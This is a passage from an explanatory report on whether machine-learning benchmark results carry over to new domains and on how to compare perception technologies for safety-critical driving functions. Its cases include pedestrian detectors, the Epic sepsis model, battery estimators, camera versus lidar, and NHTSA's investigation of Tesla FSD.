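Chance cannot explain such losses, because with 10,000 images it moves a score by about one point at most. The newest models lost the least, which is evidence against another possible cause, that researchers had tuned their models to the old test images over ten years. Such tuning should have affected the newest models most, because their developers had the longest record of earlier results to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates,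 the models recovered almost exactly their original scores. A detail of image selection that no definition of an operating domain would mention had lowered the best ImageNet model's score by about five years' worth of progress.

### Pedestrians in another city

Street scenes from different cities and cameras differ far more than two batches of Flickr photographs. In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020) trained detectors on one collection and tested them on another. The Caltech images come from a car driven in Los Angeles, and the CityPersons images come from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. The table shows log-average miss rates on the "reasonable" subset, where lower is better.

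| Detector | Caltech test, trained on Caltech | Caltech test, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons test, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons test, trained on Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet | 4.1% | 10.2% | 8.8% | 41.4% |
| CSP | 5.0% | 12.1% | 11.0% | 43.7% |
| ALFNet | 6.1% | 17.8% | 12.0% | 47.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, adapted to pedestrians | 8.7% | 21.1% | 15.4% | 46.9% |
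| Faster R-CNN, same network without adaptation | 12.2% | 17.6% | 24.1% | 52.4% |

Detectors trained on the Caltech images, which were recorded in Los Angeles, missed more than a third of the pedestrians in the European images. Caltech is a poor training set, with only 1,273 different people and fewer than one person per image on average. Detectors trained on the European images and tested on Caltech had miss rates 1.4 to 2.9 times as high as the same detectors trained on Caltech.

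The ranking on Caltech also changed with the training data. Cascade R-CNN, a general object detector, was fourth of these six when trained on Caltech but first when trained on CityPersons. The last two rows suggest a cause, because the two networks differ only in their adaptation to pedestrian benchmarks. When trained on CityPersons, the adapted version did much better than the other on CityPersons but worse on Caltech. Hasan and colleagues infer that designers had fitted their detectors to particular datasets, for example in their choice of expected box shapes. The effect is not uniform, however, since the adapted version did better on both datasets when trained on Caltech.

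All these detectors are convolutional networks. The reversals could mislead a developer choosing a detector, but they are not evidence for or against choosing convolutional networks over another technology.

More varied training data can remove much of the loss. Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN first on a large mixture of surveillance and street images and then on scenes from twelve European countries. Without training on any Caltech images, it had a miss rate of 2.5% on Caltech, lower than that of any detector in the table that was trained on Caltech.

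### Newer detectors

The later paper *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) still reports large losses in accuracy when a detector is tested on a dataset it was not trained on. The team trained an established detector on each of four datasets with the same recipe. Two of the datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K, contain driving scenes with nearly the same object classes. Tested on the dataset it was trained on, the detector reached a mean average precision of 0.402 on Cityscapes and 0.298 on BDD100K. When it was trained on one of the two and tested on the other, it reached 0.275 in one direction and 0.025 in the other. Different names for the same objects explain little of the loss, since also accepting labels with a similar meaning raised the two cross-dataset scores by no more than 0.015.

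That detector design is several years old, but current ones can fail in the same way. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) trained YOLO26s, a recent member of the YOLO family, to find two kinds of mildew, using each of two datasets in turn. Each time, the detector worked on the dataset it was trained on and failed almost completely on the other. These images come from vineyards rather than roads, and the two datasets may differ more than two cities do, but the result shows that a modern detector cannot be assumed to transfer.

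Training on a large dataset doesn't guarantee that a model will work well on other data either. *Descriptor* (2026) compares datasets for detecting pedestrians in infrared images, and models trained on one of the largest did poorly on the others. Robustness tests can also become less informative over time. ImageNet-C, a set of artificially distorted photographs, was once hard for image classifiers. According to *LAION-C* (2025), current models average around 60% or more on it, but score much lower on a new set of distortions. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that a model was trained on images with similar distortions.

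### Why the order often survives

The evidence that benchmark results carry over concerns the ranking of models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. In most cases the points lay close to a straight line. For the re-collected versions of CIFAR-10, the line accounted for more than 99% of the variation among about 1,060 models. For satellite images from later years, with each model scored on its worst-performing region, it accounted for 98%. For wildlife images from camera traps at new sites, it accounted for 88% among models pretrained on ImageNet and 54% among models trained from scratch.

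The lines are straight only on a scale that stretches both ends, so that the step from 99% to 99.9% is as long as the step from 50% to 78%. Even so, this pattern is much stronger than theory had guaranteed. The standard bound only limits the change in a model's accuracy to some measure of the distance between the two distributions. For images from two different cameras, that distance can be so large that the bound allows any change in accuracy.

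The most useful finding for choosing a technology is that logistic regression, nearest-neighbour classifiers and kernel machines fell on the same line as deep networks on CIFAR-10. Where this holds, the technology that is better on the benchmark is also better on the shifted data. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) review later evidence on ImageNet in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* and reach a similar view. In one experiment they cite, researchers built an entirely different image dataset and retrained six well-known kinds of network on it. The improvements from one network to the next were similar to those on ImageNet.

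Even if models keep the same ranking on new data, they may not meet a required accuracy threshold. Suppose the required accuracy is 97%, and a developer is considering three of the CIFAR-10 models that Recht and colleagues tested.

| Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid network with automatic augmentation | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| Shake-shake network | 97.1% | 93.0% |
| Wide residual network | 95.9% | 89.7% |

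The three models rank in the same order in both columns, so a developer who chooses by the benchmark picks the best one. But none of them meets the requirement on the new images, although two do on the original ones. To know whether the best model meets the requirement in the new domain, developers also need the position of the line, which they can find only with labelled data from that domain.

With such data, a team could run several inexpensive models on images from its own domain, fit the line, and roughly estimate the accuracy a stronger model would reach. The estimate is most reliable within the range of accuracies already measured. A requirement of 3 errors in 100,000 is far outside the range in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Recht and colleagues, where the best model made 1.6 errors in 100 on the original test images.

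Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar data was only weakly related to accuracy on new data for certain artificial distortions, such as random pixel noise, and for tissue slides from a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relationship can reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data. Wrong labels combined with many irrelevant features are enough to cause this. For example, a network might fit a mislabelled sign by relying on the tree behind it, which does little harm on similar images but causes errors on another road. A developer who wants to rely on a benchmark ranking therefore has to consider whether the training labels are correct and whether a model could predict them from the background.

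### Better architectures on a new task

Those experiments did not train the models any further. Most developers take a published architecture and train it further on their own task. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, took 19 networks with ImageNet accuracy from 57% to 83% and tuned each one extensively on six tasks that specialists had set up for practical purposes. For the networks above 70% on ImageNet, the table shows how much the fitted score on each task rises when ImageNet accuracy rises by ten points, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

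| Task | Gain per ten points on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in human cells | 2.9 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 1.1 |
| Recognising melanoma | 0.5 |
| Recognising cassava leaf disease | 0.2 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.0 |

Individual networks also scattered widely around these trends, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.44. Earlier work had found strong correlations, but on datasets that came from the web, as ImageNet did.

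A flat trend could mean that the task is so easy that every network reaches the limit. Fang and colleagues could rule this out for eye disease. The winner of a public competition had scored 0.936 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians. With larger images, additional data and more varied alterations of the training images, their 50-layer network reached 0.896 and their 152-layer network 0.890. The alterations alone added about 0.03. Higher scores were therefore possible, but using the 152-layer network, which does better on ImageNet, did not produce them.

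The trends were stronger over the full range of networks because the oldest ones were clearly worse on most tasks. ImageNet scores can therefore help a developer discard a weak family of models. Among reasonably good models, time is probably better spent on the training data than on finding a slightly higher score.

### A sepsis model in a new hospital

The harm from relying on a reported figure is clearest when a model is already in use. Epic, which sells patient-record software, offers hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model on about 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

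The Michigan team measured how often Epic's sepsis model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not. Guessing would achieve 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the team obtained 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one alert in eight concerned a patient with sepsis.

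Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because the data included 2,552 cases of sepsis. Part of the difference may come from how sepsis was defined, since Epic had used billing codes and the Michigan team used clinical criteria. Even then, the reported figure would not be the one a hospital needs, because a hospital has to detect the disease, not predict billing codes. A developer of a driving function faces the same problem when a benchmark's labels follow different rules from the safety requirement, for instance on how much of a pedestrian has to be visible.

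### Equal scores, different models

The second transfer, from the published model to the developer's own, can fail even if the data stay the same. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) explains that a large network usually has many sets of weights that give good results on held-out data, and that the set a training run ends up with depends on accidents such as the random starting weights. It calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on the test set but differ in ways that matter later.

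Researchers trained networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training, and then stress-tested them. In medical imaging, for example, they used pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. The networks scored nearly the same on the ordinary test set, but their scores differed more in the stress tests.

Miller and colleagues found that such differences can be large. They trained models to recognise tumour tissue in images from several hospitals and tested them on images from another. Among models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. The models differed in architecture as well as random seed, and wide differences remained after averaging ten runs of each. Altering the training images more aggressively reduced the spread considerably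 but did not eliminate it.

A developer cannot conclude from one published model's good performance in rain that the architecture generally performs well in rain. Running the same training code again may produce a model with the same benchmark score but a different weakness. Publications that report only their best run do not show this variation.

Repeating someone else's experiment can also give a lower average result. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists twelve training methods for a task in which the model has to work at unfamiliar locations, with average accuracies between 50.5% and 54.4%. Ordinary training averages 53.0% in that list but 48.6% in the paper's own reproduction, a difference of 4.4 points, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the twelve methods. At one location, the listed result was 49.3% with a spread of 0.6 points,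 while the reproduced result was 40.8% with a spread of 5.8 points. Choosing a method because it was two points ahead would therefore have meant relying on noise.

### Fitting the vehicle's computer

Engineers often have to shrink large networks to make them run fast enough in a car. They can store the weights with fewer bits, remove weights that contribute little (pruning), or replace the network with a smaller one. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, note that measures such as pruning typically reduce accuracy or robustness.

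Compressing a model can reduce its accuracy only slightly on an ordinary test set. Jacob and colleagues (2018), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, converted a 50-layer image classifier to 8-bit arithmetic, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.9%. But Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that pruned networks can have nearly the same overall accuracy as the originals and still behave very differently on a small group of often unusual images, which are the ones that concern a safety engineer.

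Network size also affects how well a model performs when the data change. Hasan and colleagues replaced the main part of Cascade R-CNN with MobileNet, a network for small devices, and tested both versions on CityPersons.

| Training data | Large network | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | 11.2% missed | 12.0% missed |
| EuroCity Persons | 10.9% missed | 19.1% missed |

The small network, MobileNet, has a miss rate 0.8 percentage points higher than the large network when both are trained on CityPersons, and 8.2 points higher when both are trained on another collection. A developer who measured each change separately would have found a slight improvement from the new training data and a slight loss from the smaller network. They would have expected a miss rate of about 11.7% for the two changes together, but it was 19.1%. Adding training images from a third collection lowered MobileNet's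 miss rate to 11.4%, so more varied data helped here too. MobileNet is a different network, not a compressed copy of the large one, so these numbers do not carry over to pruning. They are still reason enough to test the version that fits the vehicle on data from the operating domain instead of adding up separately measured losses.

### From Germany and a truck to British roads

Hawkins's traffic-sign detector is for a car that will drive in the United Kingdom, but its roughly 52,000 training and test images come from Germany and were taken with a different camera. Hawkins accepts the different camera because its performance is comparable and its resolution is the same. He accepts the German images because the team removes those showing signs that do not apply in Britain.

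A German dataset still lacks the signs found only in Britain, even after the German signs are removed. One of Hawkins's data requirements is an equal number of examples of every sign in the British regulations, and recordings from Germany cannot meet it. This matters less for stop signs, because both countries use a red octagon with the word STOP. But British traffic keeps to the left, so the sign usually stands on the other side of the image, and the buildings, hedges and advertisements behind it are different.

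Hawkins also expects the weights reused from the truck to speed up training "without compromising the ML safety requirements". If training is no faster, the project loses some money, but the rest of the claim concerns safety. His reason for reusing the weights, that the two driving scenes are similar, supports the safety claim only weakly. A truck's camera may sit much higher than a car's, and the retrained network could still depend on the higher viewpoint.

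Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a way to make such reasoning explicit. A measurement supports a further conclusion only together with additional assumptions. Whoever draws the conclusion has to state these assumptions, gather evidence for and against each, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The argument for the stop signs could take the following form.

| Difference | Assumption | Evidence that could support or refute it |
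|---|---|---|
| German and British roads | The detector misses no more signs on the left of the image and against British backgrounds | Labelled recordings of British stop signs |
| Two cameras | Colour, sharpness and noise are similar enough at 80 metres, beyond the equal resolution | Recordings of the same approaches with both cameras |
| Weights from a truck | After retraining, the detector does not depend on the truck's viewpoint | Comparison with detectors trained from other starting weights |

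Reviewers can check the argument because each assumption could turn out to be false. The claim that two scenes are "sufficiently similar" cannot be tested until someone specifies how similar they must be, and for which requirement.

### A pilot test before the choice

The most direct evidence comes from a small test on data from the operating domain. Before training anything, a team can run several published models from each candidate technology on a few hundred labelled images from its own roads. If a model has an error rate of 1.6% on its benchmark and that rate carries over, the team should see about 8 errors in 500 independent images from the new domain. If the rate has risen to 4.5%, as it did for the best CIFAR-10 model, the team should see about 22, far more than chance would explain. A test of this size can detect a drop in performance as large as those between the driving datasets,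 but it cannot confirm an error rate of 3 in 100,000.

Labelling costs money, so several groups have tried to predict performance from unlabelled images. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) reports average errors of roughly 6 to 8 points for four such methods on a pedestrian detector trained on CrowdHuman. The detector's true scores on nine datasets lay between 11.7 and 36.3, so errors of that size could hide much of the loss in performance. *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that current methods fail when the training data contain strong misleading associations, such as an object that nearly always appears against the same background. The pilot images therefore need labels, because this is the situation in which the developer most needs a warning.

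The team should report the results separately for each condition, because an improvement on the usual test subset can hide worse results in harder conditions. When Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN on CrowdHuman instead of CityPersons, its miss rate on the usual Caltech subset fell from 8.8% to 3.4%, but it rose from 28.8% to 32.3% for heavily occluded pedestrians and from 9.8% to 11.2% for small ones. The team also has to test conditions in combination, because good results in fog and at dusk separately do not establish that the model works in fog at dusk. *TestifAI* (2026) applied artificial disturbances to images for several models, including a classifier for German traffic signs and a recent YOLO model, and accuracy fell further as the disturbances accumulated.

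Each condition then needs enough cases of its own. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), most validation sets contained only two examples of each rare group. A model can get two images right by luck, so the validation scores were much higher than the later test scores and sometimes led to the wrong choice of training settings.

Finally, the team should train its preferred candidate several times with different random seeds and publish every result, including the worst. If all five of five runs meet the target, the exact version of the rule of three still allows, at 95% confidence, a 45% probability that the next run will fail. After ten out of ten, it allows 26%. A failed run is not dangerous in itself as long as the team tests the same model that goes into the car. But when engineers retrain that model a year later, to add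 a new sign or support a new camera, the result may again miss the target, so they have to repeat the tests.

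## How should competing technologies be compared?

ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a technology that can meet the safety requirements, not necessarily the best one available. Developers still have reason to compare several, because another technology may meet them by a wider margin or allow a safety argument that is easier to check. Published justifications do not always include such a comparison.

### Two justifications in practice

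Hawkins chooses YOLO for the traffic-sign detector because of its record in driving. His team then trains a large number of candidates, keeps those that meet the performance and robustness requirements on internal test data, and selects one that is Pareto optimal. This means that no other candidate does better on one kind of error without doing worse on the other. Suppose four candidates all satisfy SR1 and SR2:

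| Candidate | Frames with a missed sign | Frames with a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.8% |
| B | 3% | 0.3% |
| C | 4% | 0.1% |
| D | 4% | 0.5% |

B is better than D on both kinds of error, so the team can discard D. A, B and C are all Pareto optimal, and to choose between them the team has to judge how dangerous a missed sign is compared with a false one. Hawkins describes plotting the candidates' mAP, but a single score can only rank them. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same example and suggests plotting the two kinds of error separately, which makes the trade-off visible.

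All the candidates are YOLO models, so the plot justifies the choice of one model over the others but gives no information about alternatives to YOLO. If the chosen model later passes independent verification, that result also proves that the technology is adequate, but not how it compares with others. To compare technologies, the team would have to train a second family of detectors and add them to the plot. If, for every YOLO candidate, the second family had a detector with fewer errors of both kinds, YOLO would be the less accurate choice for this task and budget.

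Paterson and colleagues argue separately for the type of model and for the selected model. Test results support the claim about the selected model, and a bad result could refute it. The only evidence for the type of model is the development log, which records that others have succeeded with YOLO, and nothing in the process could refute that statement.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a task with far fewer inputs, estimating how much charge remains in a car battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat. The chosen technology is a recurrent neural network with long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries information from one time step to the next. The network, taken already trained from a 2021 paper, estimates the charge from the last 300 readings of voltage, current and temperature.

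The evidence for this choice is that such networks can model a battery's complex behaviour and that this one performed well at 25 °C. Its training data covered six discharge cycles and no charging. Skoglund and colleagues name several traditional methods but do not compare the network with any of them.

One of these methods, coulomb counting, adds up the current flowing into and out of the battery. Its main weakness is that sensor errors accumulate, but the effect is easy to calculate. In a 3 ampere-hour cell, a constant sensor error of 0.03 amperes grows to a tenth of the capacity after ten hours. The network avoids this build-up because it calculates each estimate afresh, but its error in freezing weather can't be calculated as simply. A comparison would have to run both methods on the same cycles, including charging and cold weather.

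The team tested how the network reacts to faulty sensors by forcing single bits of the readings to 0 or 1. One fault turns a scaled voltage of 0.4 into 1.6, and some faults seriously distorted the estimates. A faulty current reading would distort coulomb counting too. Since the team did not inject the same faults into a traditional estimator, the results give no reason to prefer either technology. They do support including the simple monitor in the proposed design, which can block the network's output when voltage and temperature indicate danger. In fairness, Skoglund and colleagues wanted to demonstrate an assessment process and used the network only as an example.

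### What makes a comparison fair

Each technology needs the same training data, test data and hardware limits. Even then, the result can depend on how thoroughly each model was tuned. Suppose a model's score varies across training settings with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A team that picks the best of 50 settings for its favourite but tries only one for the rival gives the favourite an expected advantage of about 1.1 points, even if the two technologies are equally good.

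Published research can make a new method look better than it is by comparing it with poorly tuned simple methods. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural methods for recommending products and could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar customers bought, often beat six of the seven when properly tuned. The seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

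In a larger sample from medicine, Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 clinical studies that compared logistic regression with more flexible machine learning. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the two performed equally well on average. In the 137 with a high risk of bias, machine learning performed clearly better, by about as much as raising the chance of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one from 0.75 to 0.81. Much of machine learning's apparent advantage in these studies therefore probably came from how the researchers made the comparison.

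Equal effort can mean the same number of settings tried, the same computing time or the same working hours. A small decision tree trains in seconds, so equal computing time would allow thousands of attempts for the tree and perhaps ten for a large network. For a safety argument, the best measure is the effort the project has the resources for, because the claim concerns models that the project could produce with its own data and budget.

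Repeated runs show whether a difference in scores is larger than the variation due to random seeds. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.5 points and the team trains each technology five times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.3 points. A lead of one point would then be fairly convincing, but a lead of 0.4 could easily be chance.

Using the same test cases also makes the comparison more sensitive, because the team can ignore every case on which both models are right or both are wrong. Suppose model A fails on 15 signs that model B recognises, and B fails on 30 that A recognises. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 4% of such tests. The team has to count each sign only once, because repeated frames of the same sign would exaggerate the evidence.

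### Do small gains matter?

David Hand argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) that much of the apparent progress in classification has little practical value. Simple methods find the main structure in the data, and complex ones add small improvements. In real use, these improvements are often smaller than the uncertainty from population changes after training, wrong labels, partly arbitrary class definitions, and scores that may not measure what the user cares about.

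Hand compared linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s, with the best published result on each of ten datasets. The simple method achieved 85% to 100% of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. He also used bank loan data to show the effect of a changing population. A decision tree was better than the linear method at first, but its advantage shrank for later applicants.

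His measure is misleading for safety requirements, which limit the number of errors. On one of the ten datasets, the linear method achieved 91% of the possible improvement, but its error rate was 8.3%, about six times the best method's 1.4%. On the German traffic signs, linear discriminant analysis would achieve about 96% of the best network's improvement but make roughly 15 times as many errors.

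The claim that gains vanish in real use is also false for some image tasks. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Miller and colleagues, the same line related accuracy on the original test images to accuracy on new ones for both simple classifiers and deep networks, so the networks kept their lead on new images. Hand's argument is more persuasive for tabular data, where each input is a meaningful quantity such as a temperature or a patient's age. Many safety-related monitoring functions use such data.

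Recent benchmarks for tabular data support him in part. *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh et al., 2023) compared 19 algorithms on 176 datasets. Boosted trees are series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. On surprisingly many datasets, the difference between boosted trees and neural networks was negligible or mattered less than light tuning of the trees.

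TabArena, a benchmark that Erickson and colleagues introduced in 2025, meets more of the conditions for a fair comparison than most benchmarks. Its maintainers selected 51 datasets by hand from more than a thousand and tuned the models extensively. Boosted trees still performed well, but neural networks caught up when they had more computing time and the maintainers combined several versions of each. Networks pretrained on many other tables did best on small datasets.

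Pretrained networks have since improved. In November 2025, Prior Labs reported that its TabPFN-2.5 beat XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on every small or medium-sized classification dataset in its comparison when both used default settings. It also reported a substantial lead over tuned trees. Prior Labs was testing its own product, but its results make it hard to argue that no newer method outperforms the older ones.

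Benchmark rankings do not show how much an improvement matters. TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating in which a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of comparisons. Against a model with a 10% error rate on every dataset, a model with a 9.9% error rate wins as often as one with a 1% error rate. A developer therefore needs the error rates on similar datasets as well as the rating, and has to check whether the difference would hold if the sensor or season changed.

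### Interpretability

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is a leading advocate of simple models for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions...* (2019), she objects to the common practice of training an opaque model and then producing a separate explanation of it. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace the model. If it matches in only 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users cannot tell which ones.

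Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are generally less accurate. She argues that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably interpretable. In her best-known example, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted whether someone would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program that may use more than 130 items of information.

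The case is weaker for images. Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, and that show the user the matches. *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann et al., 2021) found that slight noise or ordinary image compression could change which parts such a network rated as similar, in ways that made no sense to people. The displayed matches may therefore not show a reviewer what the network responds to.

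Other critics doubt that seeing how a model works helps as much as Rudin expects. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), people used a model to estimate apartment prices. Those who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process. The philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues that doctors often rely on treatments whose mechanism nobody understands, and that careful evidence of accuracy matters more than an explanation.

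Both objections have less force before deployment. Unlike a driver or a home buyer, a safety reviewer has weeks to examine a model and can find errors that the test data conceal. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. A rule-based model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, but only because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the rule would have withheld the treatment that kept them alive.

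The neural network was the most accurate model, scoring 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, where guessing scores 0.5. The researchers still decided not to use it on patients. They could remove the asthma rule from a readable model, but they did not know what similar errors the network had learned. Higher accuracy on the same records would not have revealed the problem, because making the error improved a model's score on those records.

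By 2015, Caruana and colleagues no longer had to accept the lower accuracy. They used a model that doctors can inspect and correct, which adds up a separate curve for each input and a separate term for each of a few pairs of inputs. On one dataset from the 1990s project, it scored 0.858, slightly better than a random forest at 0.846.

### Speed and verification

A model also has to finish its calculations in time, and the slowest ones matter more than the average. At 108 km/h, a car with a camera that records ten frames per second travels three metres between frames. If one frame in a thousand takes half a second to process, then about every 100 seconds the car travels 15 metres without a new result.

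MLPerf Automotive, released in 2025 by the industry group MLCommons and the Autonomous Vehicle Computing Consortium, measures the speed of automotive computers. Its first version covers two- and three-dimensional object detection and the labelling of every pixel in an image. The benchmark specifies reference models and requires submissions to preserve their accuracy, so it mainly compares hardware and software. A developer can use it to check whether a computer runs a certain kind of network quickly enough, but not to rank the networks. A network's speed on one supplier's chip is also weak evidence of its speed on another's, because a chip may support some types of layer much better than others.

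Technologies also differ in how far engineers can verify them. A decision tree with 12 end points divides all inputs into 12 regions, and an engineer can check the output in each. Paterson and colleagues note that formal methods cannot yet handle many of the networks used in industry. For the road-sign example, they describe DeepCert, a tool that represents haze by a single strength value. For each test image, it can prove that haze below a certain strength will not change a network's classification. Such a proof is closer to a safety requirement than one about arbitrary pixel changes, but verifying the position of the boxes would require another method.

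A less accurate technology can be the better choice if engineers can check it more thoroughly. Suppose a battery monitor must miss no more than 1% of dangerous conditions. In a fair test, a neural network misses 0.2% and a small decision tree misses 0.5%. The engineers can check each branch of the tree against battery physics and test it separately, so they add 0.3 percentage points for what the test may have overlooked. They can't check the network this way, so they add 1 percentage point. The upper limits on the miss rate are then 0.8% for the tree and 1.2% for the network, so only the tree meets the requirement.

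The outcome of this example depends on the allowances, so the engineers have to defend them with evidence, such as how earlier models of each kind performed after a change of domain. The reasoning also works only if the simple technology is accurate enough to begin with.

### Cameras and lidar

The most public dispute over perception technology is about sensors. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and others also use lidar. Strictly, this is a choice of system architecture, but it determines which networks a developer can use and what those networks can achieve.

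The table gives nuScenes benchmark results for four well-known detectors. CenterPoint (2021) and TransFusion-L (2022) use lidar, StreamPETR (2023) uses cameras, and BEVFusion (2022) uses both. The nuScenes detection score gives half its weight to mean average precision and half to errors in position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes.

| Detector | Sensors | Mean average precision | nuScenes detection score | Average position error |
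|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 0.603 | 0.673 | 0.26 m |
| TransFusion-L | Lidar | 0.655 | 0.702 | 0.26 m |
| StreamPETR, largest version | Cameras | 0.620 | 0.676 | 0.47 m |
| BEVFusion | Both | 0.702 | 0.729 | 0.26 m |

The best camera detector in this group slightly outscores a lidar detector that is two years older, which shows how quickly cameras closed the large gap that Ceccarelli and Montecchi found among older detectors. But the camera detector's position errors are almost twice as large, and the error calculation includes only detections within two metres of the true position, which leaves out the worst errors. Its score also depends on an image network with about 300 million parameters. With a smaller network, StreamPETR's mean average precision is 0.550, so a developer has to find out which version the car's computer can run.

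The nuScenes scenes include rain and darkness, but the ranking has no separate scores for rain, darkness, fog or low sun. The BEVFusion paper does give separate results for night scenes. The mean average precision of CenterPoint, a lidar detector, fell 44%, from 0.628 by day to 0.354 at night. An older camera detector lost a larger share of its score, falling 60%, from 0.337 to 0.135. Lidar provides its own light, so darkness alone cannot explain CenterPoint's decline. The night scenes probably differ in other ways, such as the types of vehicle in them.

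For other conditions, researchers often rely on artificial disturbances. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong et al., 2023) tested 24 detectors against 27 kinds of disturbance. Camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable to disturbed images, and detectors that combined cameras with lidar were more robust. But simulated fog may differ from real fog, and real fog also affects lidar. When Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter tested four lidar sensors in a fog chamber in 2018, dense fog sharply reduced their range. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* therefore understates the problem for lidar when it claims that such conditions have little effect on radar or lidar. The claim is much more accurate for radar, whose longer waves pass through fog.

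### The investigation into Tesla

An ongoing investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) provides evidence from the road. Despite its name, the version under investigation is a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise. Tesla began to abandon radar in mid-2021 and at the same time introduced a degradation detection system, software that is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

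NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update to the degradation detection might have affected three of the nine listed crashes. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the agency is examining whether six more crashes are related.

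NHTSA's engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, and is the step that typically precedes a recall. NHTSA had not established a defect when it wrote to Tesla on 2 July 2026, and its letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), still refers to an "alleged defect". In the letter, NHTSA demands all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The deadline for Tesla's answer is 12 August, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek.

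Nine crashes do not show that cameras alone are worse than cameras with radar or lidar. To calculate a crash rate, NHTSA needs to know how far people drove with FSD in poor visibility, and to compare sensors it would need the same figure for similar cars with radar. The letter requests monthly mileage, but not broken down by visibility. The count may also be too low, because NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. Also, NHTSA (2026) is investigating whether FSD detects poor visibility and alerts the driver in time. Tesla might be able to correct such a defect with better warnings, without changing the sensors.

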